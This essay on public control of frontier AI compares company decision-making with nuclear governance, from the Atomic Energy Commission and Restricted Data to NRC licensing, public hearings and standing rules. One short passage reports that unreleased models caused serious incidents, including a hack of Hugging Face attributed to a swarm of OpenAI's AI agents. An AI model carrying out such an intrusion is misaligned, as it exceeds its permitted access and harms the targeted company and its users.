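# Public control of advanced AI: what nuclear, arms-control and export-control governance offer as models

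## Who decides about advanced AI, and what public accountability requires

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies do most of the work of developing them, and the leading ones include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. How much say public institutions should have in these companies' decisions is a legal and political question as much as a technical one, and people who debate it borrow heavily from how governments have handled nuclear technology and weapons.

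Developers train a model by running a very large calculation over data, and *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations in that calculation. Legislators often set a threshold for it, so that a law covers only models above that level. Training produces *model weights*, the numbers that the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, even without the developer's permission. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, and its developer cannot recall it. *Licensing* is a rule that forbids an activity until a public body permits it. US federal law requires a licence to run a nuclear power plant but not to train or release a frontier model, though current bills would give a public body some power to license these activities.

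### The decisions at stake

Between the plan for a new model and its use by the public, somebody has to make six decisions:

- Whether to start a large training run. Once it ends, the weights exist, and a thief can copy them.
- How to secure the weights against criminals, foreign states and the company's own staff.
- Whether to use the model inside the company, for instance to write code or do research, before outsiders see it.
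- Whether the model is safe enough, which means choosing a tolerable level of risk and judging whether the tests show the model to be below it.
- Whether to release it, and whether as a product or as open weights.
- Who gets access: everyone, paying businesses, vetted researchers, a government.

Companies now make most of these decisions. OpenAI, for example, handles every step internally under its *Preparedness Framework*, a procedure for severe risks. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) reported in an update on its voluntary commitments.

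The law regulates some of what companies do with advanced AI. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet requirements in California and the European Union. The risks it covers include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI must explain how it assesses such risks and report certain incidents to the authorities, but the company itself decides before deployment whether the remaining risk is acceptable. President Trump and the heads of the large AI companies left this arrangement largely in place in late September 2026. The executives agreed to voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments, instead of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The conspicuous exception to company control is an export order that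 the US government issued against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

In November it became clearer how much depends on these private judgements. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they have released, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that puts it at a disadvantage.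 Because the sources are anonymous and the article does not say how many employees "many" means, it cannot establish how widespread the fear is. There is no doubt that the models exist, since an Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

An AI model can affect people outside the company that built it even if it is never released. Mills attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Claims Journal describes the attackers as a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents. A licensing rule that applied only at release would not have covered these incidents.

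Most Americans tell pollsters that they want a different arrangement, but they agree less on who should run it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% would generally give the government the final say, 16% would give it to the company, and 35% were not sure. The survey also found that 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk", but the question left out the harder issue of who would make that finding. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to addressing it. When asked in October to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% of respondents chose independent experts outside both government and industry, 33% a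 new federal agency, and 21% the AI companies. Support for an outside check is therefore strong, and considerably stronger than support for having officials do the checking.

### Control by government and accountability to the public

Moving a decision from a company to a government changes who holds the power. It does not by itself make the holder answer to anyone. A public body can act in secret, or arbitrarily, or beyond the reach of any court. Public accountability is something more specific: the duty of whoever decides to act under law, disclose, give reasons, hear objections and face correction. A legislature can lay that duty on a company as well as on a ministry. Five questions test whether a given decision meets it:

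1. Who decides, and under what law?
2. What does the decider have to disclose?
3. Does the decider have to give reasons?
4. Who can object?
5. Who can overturn the decision, or punish the decider?

Suppose a company has trained a model that finds unknown flaws in the software used by hospitals and power grids. The model could help defenders repair those systems or help attackers break into them. The company wants to release it next month.

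If the company decides, its chief executive acts under a policy that the company wrote and can rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, which the company describes as voluntary, is the ninth version since 2023. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

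A company can do rather well on disclosure and giving reasons. Anthropic has committed to publishing risk reports, with some passages redacted, that explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute, adds that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, must approve a decision to proceed if it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk the company adds to what others are creating anyway. A company does worse on the last two questions, who can object and who can reverse the decision. Employees and reviewers invited by the company can object, but the hospital has no standing to do so. In this imagined case, only the company's own board can reverse the decision before any harm occurs.

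If a minister instead forbids the release by letter, under a national-security statute, that is a real improvement on the first question, because an elected legislature passed the statute. But the ministry does worse than the company did on the second and third questions. The letter may be secret and may give only a sentence of reasons. The company may be able to object, but a hospital that wanted to use the model to check its own systems may never learn of the order. A court could annul the order, though judges tend to defer to governments on national security, and legislators can hardly correct a decision they have not heard of.

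A different statute could require the ministry to publish a draft decision, hold a hearing, give written reasons and face an appeal. That ministry would do better than either on all five questions, but it would also be slow. If a rival released a similar model in the meantime, the hospital would be no safer despite having had a hearing.

### The case for public decision, and the case against

The best argument for public decision is that a frontier model might harm people who never consented to the risk, including many who never bought it, agreed to its terms or heard of the company. One example would be a patient who dies because an AI-assisted attack has shut down a hospital. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) argues more generally that AI affects medicine, work and justice so widely that every citizen has a stake in it, yet technology companies and policymakers still make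 the decisions. The companies also profit from going ahead, and employees told Mills that they fear executives will put profits ahead of safety.

The argument for public control of advanced AI rests on the size of the possible harm and the inability of any one company to deal with it alone. Lack of consent is not a sufficient reason, since society lets drivers and factories impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Anthropic itself argues that no company can deal with the harm alone, even though this weakens the case for its own independence. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, so the company thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Blocking a model can also harm people without their consent, such as a patient who would have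 lived with its help.

The first objection to public decision-making is that the public lacks the necessary knowledge. Ter-Minassian collects the reasons for leaving decisions to experts: a majority cannot settle a scientific question, exaggerated hopes and fears distort public debate, and AI develops faster than democratic bodies deliberate. But those experts could work for a regulator rather than for the companies. The argument for company control therefore has to be that no such regulator can exist, because the people who understand frontier models work for the firms that build them. This argument has some merit, but the companies know less than it assumes. Anthropic concedes that it cannot say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and Mills reports that researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. This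 uncertainty makes the question of who may take the risk more pressing.

The other objection is that a government could abuse its power to decide who may use the most capable models, which is harder to address with a bigger budget. It could reserve the models for itself, favour its friends, or use them against its opponents, and citizens cannot leave a state as easily as customers can switch companies. Distrust of politicians on AI is common. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that 39% of 2,140 US adults surveyed trusted neither party to handle AI well. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 74% of respondents also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The fourth and fifth questions are therefore especially important, because a power to block a model is much less dangerous when outsiders can contest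 its use and a court can overturn it.

### Why nuclear and munitions precedents dominate

Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people were comparing AI to nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024) recall in *AI and the A-bomb* that leading AI scientists signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear plants. The comparison appeals partly because of catastrophic risk, and partly because both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs that a government can try to control (uranium or plutonium for nuclear technology, advanced chips for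 AI).

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Hatz selected works that use the nuclear analogy, so her sample cannot show how it compares with other analogies. She relies on earlier reviews for her judgement that nuclear models appear dominant in proposals about catastrophic and international security risks, and she notes that the EU's AI Act drew more on product-safety law than on nuclear models.

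Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Works on the early development of a transformative technology look back to the 1940s and mostly draw warnings. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed, on one reading because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to cement American dominance. Work on international security adapts ideas such as deterrence, although scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy. The most common subject in work on international institutions and agreements is an "IAEA for AI". Most analysts of this idea stress that software is far harder to monitor than nuclear material, and several favour monitoring chips instead. Works on domestic safety regulation are more recent and fairly optimistic. They look to nuclear and aviation regulators for ways to make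 developers demonstrate safety in advance.

Critics of the analogy object that nuclear technology and AI are too different. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas the AI system that helps a chemist find a drug may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Hatz's central finding responds to this kind of criticism. She argues that scholars use the analogy in ways that do not need a close match, so even a nuclear policy that plainly would not work for AI is useful to study. The analogy gives them a vocabulary for strategic problems, a source of cautionary tales, and a way to discuss ambitious proposals that would otherwise sound naive.

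The reply is persuasive up to a point, but it reduces what the analogy can prove. Niels Bohr was able to propose international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, which makes a similar idea for AI respectable but doesn't show whether it would work. None of the four areas is specifically about whether the nuclear authorities answered to the public.

Hatz reports that the release of trained model weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Unlike a reactor, weights can be copied easily. Encryption software, which can also be copied easily, offers a partial precedent, since the US government controlled its export as a munition for years. Governments also already have export laws that they can apply to AI without waiting for a new statute.

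Another difference Hatz lists is that private industry leads in AI, while nuclear technology began under the state. This bears directly on who decides. After 1945, American legislators had to settle how tightly the government should control a technology it already owned.

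## The US Atomic Energy Commission, 1946–1974: public ownership and official secrecy

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a secret army programme, and almost nobody in Congress knew what it was for. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2004 study *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, officials hid its money in the budgets of several agencies, and the chairmen of four committees approved the spending on behalf of the rest of Congress. When the war ended, Congress had never debated the programme, and the army held the plants, the plutonium and enriched uranium, and most of the knowledge.

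### From the army to a civilian commission

Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill drafted by the War Department on 3 October 1945, and President Truman urged Congress to pass it. The May–Johnson bill would have put atomic research and production under a commission with a powerful administrator. Military officers could have held the top posts in some circumstances, and the president would have had little power to dismiss anyone. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill alongside the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history, they argued that only government control could prevent misuse.

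May allowed one day of hearings. Scientists who had worked on the bomb, including Leo Szilard and Harold Urey, were outraged and went to Washington to lobby. They founded a federation with a small office and one secretary, and won the support of the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations. The Chicago scientists also recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to critique the bill in detail, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

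Many of the scientists disliked military control, but their strongest objection would also apply to a civilian body. A petition from the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories, quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, warned of a commission "virtually immune from outside criticism or review". The commission's own security rules could stop anyone from disclosing actions that deserved criticism.

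Truman withdrew his support for the bill. The museum credits the scientists and the public outcry, while the Congressional Research Service says the White House noticed how much the bill would reduce the president's own authority. Both explanations can be true, but a similar campaign by scientists over AI might not coincide with a president's interest in keeping power, as this one did.

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, held long hearings and in December 1945 introduced a rival bill that put a civilian commission in charge and, in its first form, let basic science circulate freely. Groves thought it too weak on security, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the Oak Ridge weapons plant. The mood in Congress changed in February 1946, when news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Legislators added a committee to represent the army and navy, dropped the section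 on free circulation and set heavy punishments for passing on secrets. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes these last-minute changes as a defeat for some of the scientists' aims. The museum says instead that the restrictions on sharing knowledge were relaxed, which is hard to reconcile with a statute that allowed the death penalty for disclosing atomic data. Truman signed the act on 1 August 1946.

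### How the commission worked

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a U.S. Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time members. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The commission owned all plutonium and enriched uranium in the United States, whoever had produced it. Only the commission could lawfully own a plant capable of making enough of the material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Researchers could borrow small quantities, but never enough to build a weapon. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for weapons or for producing the material.

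The commission owned the plants but hired companies and universities to run most of them. General Electric, for instance, ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. The Act let the commission set safety and security rules for these contractors, who also had to report to it, accept frequent inspections and get permission before subcontracting. Contractors kept some of the knowledge, but they could not decide what to make or sell the output to anyone else. The president decided at least once a year how much material the plants should produce and whether to go on building bombs.

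Judged by the five questions, this arrangement looks good on paper. A public body made the decisions under a published statute. It had to report to Congress every January and July, and people it harmed could sue it under the ordinary law on reviewing government agencies. Still, Representative Clare Boothe Luce said that many legislators felt torn between a distaste for the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and a fear of doing without it. Suing the commission or challenging it in Congress also required someone outside to know what it had done, and the Act gave that knowledge to very few people.

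### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had eighteen members, nine from each house of Congress, and no more than five from each house could belong to the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and every bill on atomic energy went to the committee. It was the only permanent joint committee in modern times able to send legislation to the floor.

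The committee drew power from its access to secret information. Senator Stuart Symington learned how many atomic weapons his country had and where it kept them only when he joined it in 1971, after eighteen years on the Senate Armed Services Committee. From 1951 the commission had to submit certain decisions to the committee thirty days before acting on them, which gave members time to block them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that vetoes of this general kind are unconstitutional. The committee's senators also used their say over appointments, and in 1958 they confirmed John McCone as the commission's chairman only after he had promised to run it as they wished.

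The Congressional Research Service calls the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. It is hard to find a better model for stopping an executive agency from ignoring the legislature. But the committee's members believed in atomic energy, and from late 1949 they pressed a cautious commission to expand. Observers credit them with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. One member, Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which policies the committee decided and which the commission did. The committee had gone from overseeing the commission to managing atomic energy jointly with it, and it deliberated mostly in secret, so voters could not easily tell whom to blame.

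### Restricted Data

An ordinary government secret starts when an official decides that a document is secret. Restricted Data starts the other way round, and people often describe it as "born secret". Under the 1946 Act it worked like this:

1. The law defined a subject: all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power.
2. Anything on that subject was Restricted Data unless the commission decided that publishing it would not harm national security. Nobody had to stamp it first.
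3. The rule applied to anyone who had the data, lawfully or not, including people who had never worked for the government.
4. Before contractors could give a person access, the FBI had to investigate that person's character, associations and loyalty, and the commission had to approve.
5. Disclosing the data with reason to believe that it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation carried up to ten years in prison. With intent to do either, the maximum rose to twenty years, and a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death where the aim was to injure the United States.

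The commission could also ask a court to forbid a disclosure before it happened.

The category still exists, now under the Department of Energy. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, new information that meets its definition is presumed secret until the department's Director of Classification decides otherwise. Unlike other secrets, it never becomes public automatically after a set number of years. The department has limited its power over private work. According to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*, only the secretary or deputy secretary can classify privately generated information, in writing, and the department must then notify the public. The notice need not include any details of the decision, such as what the work was about or why it was classified.

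### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

The hardest test of this law came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates and written an article about it for The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine. He said he had relied on public information. On 27 February the managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

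Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin set out the arguments in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). *The Progressive* magazine argued that anyone diligent could find the same facts, and that readers needed them to see how futile official secrecy was. The government conceded that some of the material was public, but argued that scattered public facts can become dangerous once someone combines them. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, swore that the magazine's article described design ideas absent from the public literature.

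Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case on three grounds: the history described past events, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no specific statute applied.

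The judge decided the matter on the grounds that a later court could lift a wrongful ban, while wrongly allowing the magazine to publish might result in nuclear war. He proposed mediation, and when that failed he issued an injunction on 26 March, which he described as the first of its kind in American history.

The reasoning is careful, but it could justify almost any restriction if a judge weighs a delay in publishing against the end of civilisation without considering how likely that end is. Warren did ask how much the article would help another country, but he had to rely largely on sworn opinions from experts who flatly disagreed. The public could read his reasons but not the evidence needed to judge whether they were right. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin held a closed hearing on the magazine's request to lift the injunction.

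The key ideas came out anyway in September, when a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing them. The government dropped its case a day later (Babcock and O'Toole, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, The Washington Post, 1979), and the magazine ran the article in November (*United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, First Amendment Encyclopedia). Because the case ended before any higher court had ruled, nobody knows whether the Constitution allows the government to make a private citizen's own work secret from the moment it is created.

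That gap matters more now than in 1979, because a capable AI model can assemble public facts on almost any subject in minutes, while Morland spent months assembling them into a design. Under the government's theory, the model's answer could be Restricted Data even if every fact behind it came from a library.

### What the closed system produced

The commission tested bombs in Nevada and the Pacific and was also the main authority on whether the fallout was dangerous. On 1 March 1954, its Bravo test in the Marshall Islands released about two and a half times as much energy as the bomb's designers had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. The commission took until February 1955 to publish an account of how far dangerous fallout from such a bomb could spread.

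Utah ranchers lost thousands of sheep after the 1953 nuclear tests in Nevada and sued the government. In 1956 a federal judge, Sherman Christensen, accepted the government's evidence that radiation had not killed the sheep. In 1982, after seeing documents that the ranchers had not seen at trial, he concluded that the government had deceived his court. An appeals court reversed him, so fraud was not legally established. Still, the ranchers had everything the 1946 Act promised, including a court hearing, but had to argue about radiation with the agency that held most of the measurements. In 1990 Congress apologised to people harmed by the tests and set up a compensation fund.

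Later regulations appear to address these temptations. By 2014, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions* (2014) barred officials from making information Restricted Data to conceal lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment, or delay the release of information bearing solely on public health.

The commission also used its control of security clearances against an internal critic, J. Robert Oppenheimer. He had directed Los Alamos and then chaired the commission's scientific advisers, who in 1949 opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, citing his past associations with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the 1954 hearing, the commission's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI was tapping Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The panel found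 him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one, a day before his contract was due to expire. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy annulled the decision because the process had been unfair and had broken the commission's own rules.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay by the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the FBI and a congressional committee pursued members of the scientists' federation that had lobbied for civilian control, and how the members' lawyers often could not get relevant information. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that the classification system cut off legitimate research, held back private investment and silenced political debate, but did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bombs.

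The charge that secrecy silenced critics is well supported. Its failure against the Soviet Union is a weaker criticism of the 1946 Act, because the most damaging spies did their work during the war, when the army ran the program. No one knows how many other countries would have built bombs sooner if the designs had been public. Secrecy may have both slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and damaged democratic debate.

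### Why Congress dismantled it

The 1946 Act required the commission both to develop atomic energy for the public's benefit and to set the standards that protected the public from it. While the government owned everything, few people outside noticed the conflict. It became harder to ignore after a new Act in 1954 let private companies build power reactors under licence. The commission then had to judge the safety of an industry it was trying to create, and if it demanded an expensive safety system, it slowed its own programme. Through the 1960s and early 1970s, groups worried about reactor accidents argued that no agency could do both jobs honestly.

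In 1974 Congress passed, and President Ford signed, a law that abolished the commission and divided its work between two agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and an energy research agency took over development and the weapons plants. The split was incomplete because the new regulator had no authority over most of the weapons plants. Congress did not set up an independent safety board for them until 1988, and the board can only make recommendations.

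Some of the Joint Committee's own members had begun to doubt nuclear power, which weakened the unity that had made it so effective, and other committees took over parts of its jurisdiction. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished it the following year, with effect from 20 September 1977 according to the U.S. Code. The same law kept the most useful part of the old system by requiring that the ordinary committees of both houses be kept fully and currently informed. This allowed more legislators, with less of a shared mission, to ask questions.

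### A state-run project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI at least as capable as people. It mostly proposed funding and long-term contracts for private companies, which would leave those companies, rather than an army laboratory, in charge of much of the work.

A project that the government actually ran could use the state's counter-intelligence services to protect model weights, and it would have no investors waiting for a product. If a model turned out to be dangerous, officials could keep it in the laboratory without losing customers. That would address the fear of the employees who told Mills that executives will put profits ahead of safety.

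The public had no part in the wartime Manhattan Project, and the 1946 Act, despite its secrecy, tried to correct that. A literal Manhattan Project for AI would take six decisions away from a few companies and give them to a few officials, whose budget most legislators could not read. Governments also have reasons to hurry, since fear of a rival can drive them as profit drives companies. Secrecy might also provide only a short lead. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who expects the key ideas to leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind and little time for safety work. Secrecy can even alert rivals. Aidinoff and Kaiser report that when American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission, Soviet physicists noticed and took the silence as confirmation that a bomb was possible.

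Nationalisation would go further, since the state would take over the companies' models and computing centres. Its supporters can point to 1946 as proof that a democracy can do this openly, by statute, with compensation for owners and a right to go to court. Nationalisation would end the race between American companies, because only one developer would be left. It would also give the public a legal claim on the profits.

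Public ownership would not by itself give the public a say in how the models are used. A regulator can refuse a company permission, the company can sue, and outsiders learn a good deal from such disputes. After nationalisation, the same agency might both develop the models and regulate them, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear technology, and it could classify the test results. The government would also have sole use of the strongest models, and could use them to monitor its opponents. A separate regulator with its own access to the models would reduce this danger, but the history of the nuclear weapons plants suggests that governments are slow to set one up for their own secret work.

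Others want several countries to run an AI laboratory together. The usual model is CERN, the European particle-physics centre, whose member states share the cost and send delegates to its council. A shared laboratory could give smaller countries a say in decisions now made without them, and no single government could easily turn it against its own citizens. It could also study safety without having a product to sell.

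CERN's founding convention, however, excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. A laboratory that trained frontier models could hardly publish weights that might help someone attack a hospital, and if it kept them secret, its members would argue over who could use them. Citizens would then have to rely on a delegate appointed by a minister to represent them in meetings that might be closed. CERN's approach is better suited to research that members can safely share, such as methods for testing AI models, but companies would still make the decisions about their own models.

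### Taking over what the state does not own

The 1946 Act required the president to transfer the Manhattan Project's property from one part of the government to another, so Congress did not have to seize an industry. The few private owners of fissile material were entitled to compensation, and an owner who thought the commission's offer too low could take half of it and sue for the rest. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, notes that risky nuclear technology was still largely in the hands of states even in the mid-1950s, when governments laid the foundations of the international nuclear order.

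Frontier AI is in private hands, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property that it takes. The leading developers are worth at least hundreds of billions of dollars. By comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about two billion dollars at the time. Keeping the staff may be a bigger problem than the price, since they could resign and work elsewhere after the government bought their company. The old commission's contracts suggest a cheaper arrangement, in which the government owns the most powerful computing centres and pays companies to run them under inspection. That would keep the experts, but the government would rely on them to explain what it owned.

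Neither purchase nor contract would give the US government control over chips and models made abroad. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using Dutch machines, and companies in China and France train their own models. The 1946 monopoly also covered only the United States, but it could be complete there because a kilogram of plutonium is in one place at a time and has one owner. Open model weights, by contrast, are already on computers around the world, and the government would not control those copies even if it took title to every American model.

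Even for reactors, Congress kept the monopoly for only eight years. It wanted private money and engineers, so from 1954 it let companies own nuclear power plants if they first obtained a licence.

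## Licensing nuclear power plants: safety cases, public hearings and inspectors

To get a licence under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company has to show that its plant will adequately protect public health and safety. Since January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has decided whether plants meet this standard. The president appoints the NRC's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

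TerraPower, co-founded by Bill Gates, recently went through the first half of the process. In March 2024 it applied to build a reactor near Kemmerer, Wyoming. Its design uses liquid sodium as a coolant, while every commercial reactor now running in the United States uses water, so the NRC had to judge a kind of plant it had little experience with.

### Proving safety before building

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes two routes a company can take to license a nuclear plant. TerraPower chose the older one, in which a company first gets a permit to build and later applies for a licence to operate. The newer route, which dates from 1989, combines the permit and the licence. The combined licence lists the tests that the finished plant must pass before anyone loads fuel.

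On both routes the company must write a safety analysis report describing the design, the site, possible accidents and the equipment that would prevent or contain them. Engineers in many industries call such a document a safety case, meaning an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place.

The safety case traditionally centers on a list of design-basis accidents, which the plant must withstand without harm to people or the environment. For a water-cooled reactor, the classic example is a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. The applicant calculates how hot the fuel would become, assuming that outside power fails at the same moment and that one piece of safety equipment does not work. The metal tubes that hold the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), because hotter metal reacts quickly with steam and turns brittle. If the calculated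 temperature is too high, the applicant has to change the design.

This method covers only the accidents that somebody thought to list. In 1975 the government's Reactor Safety Study introduced probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates both how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes its three levels: damage to the core, release of radiation from the containment building, and illness or death among people exposed. Analysts follow a chain of failures and multiply the probabilities. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and emergency cooling fails one time in 1,000, the two should coincide about once in a million years, provided nothing causes both failures at once. The 1975 study relied on uncertain equipment data and overlooked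 causes such as earthquakes and ageing, and the NRC moved away from it in early 1979.

Someone also has to decide what probability is low enough. In 1986 the NRC adopted a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk people nearby already face of dying in an accident. Guerra and Khlaaf write that the engineer Chauncey Starr, who helped found the field, thought science alone could not set such a limit, because it depends on what a society is willing to accept.

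### Outside advice and environmental review

NRC staff first check that an application is complete enough to review. They hold a public meeting near the site and put the documents, except for trade secrets and security details, in a public database. Then they examine the design, the geology, the company's competence and the emergency plans, and publish their conclusions in a safety evaluation report.

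A separate group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviews the application and reports directly to the commissioners. It sent its report on Kemmerer to the NRC chairman in November 2025. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (2026) traces these reviews to a dispute over a reactor near Detroit. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission approved the reactor's construction, although its advisers doubted that anyone had shown it could run safely there, and tried to keep their letter from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law, making its reports on applications public and requiring a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objected. Part of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody was harmed.

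A court ruling gave the environmental review its force. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission's rules allowed its hearing boards to ignore those effects unless a party to the hearing raised them. In 1971, in a case about Maryland's Calvert Cliffs plant, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to weigh the effects itself, even if no one raised them. The staff now publish a draft environmental statement, take comments from the public and other agencies, and answer them in the final version. The ruling matters for any regulator whose decisions affect people who can't afford to hire experts.

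### Who can object

A panel of three administrative judges (one lawyer and two technical experts) normally hears a dispute over a licence. Anyone may send the panel a statement. To become a party, with the right to present evidence and appeal, a person must pass two tests. The NRC's *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards* describes the origins of both.

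The first is standing, a personal stake in the outcome. The NRC presumes that anyone who lives within 50 miles of a proposed reactor, or often visits that area, has one. Applicants have challenged this rule, arguing that a serious accident is too unlikely to count as a real threat. The commission answered that standing depends on the harm an accident would do, not on its probability. A licensing board added that the only estimate of the probability at that stage is the applicant's own, which an objector may want to dispute.

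The second test, which is harder to meet, is to submit an admissible "contention". Since 1989, this has required an objector to state facts or expert opinion and show a genuine dispute with the application. A rancher 30 miles from Kemmerer would automatically have standing, but a contention that said only "I am afraid of sodium fires" would not be admitted. The rancher would need, for example, an engineer who could identify the page where TerraPower assumes too small a leak.

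The NRC tightened this test because the old one admitted almost any contention. Objectors could even copy theirs from a case about another reactor. In the dispute over the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina, objectors proposed 500 contentions, the board admitted 60, and after two years of negotiation the parties argued about ten. But B. Paul Cotter, the NRC's chief administrative judge at the time, thought timing was part of the problem. Objectors had to file before the staff had published their evaluation, so everyone argued from an incomplete record. He would have let objectors file later and given judges more power to dismiss weak claims. The commission raised the threshold instead, which places most of the burden on objectors, who have neither the applicant's data nor its budget.

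A party that loses can go to a federal appeals court, though judges rarely question the NRC's technical judgments. People whom the NRC refuses to admit as parties have fewer options. In *Beyond Nuclear v. NRC* (2024), environmental groups and an oil company had challenged a proposed storage site for spent fuel in New Mexico. A licensing board found all their contentions inadmissible, and the court upheld the refusal to admit them. In 2025 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a similar site in Texas, that people who fail to become parties cannot ask a court to review the licence itself. The NRC therefore has considerable influence over who can challenge its licences in court.

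### Inspectors, shutdowns and insurance

Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants, normally at least two per site. They can go where they like without notice, and they leave the site after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

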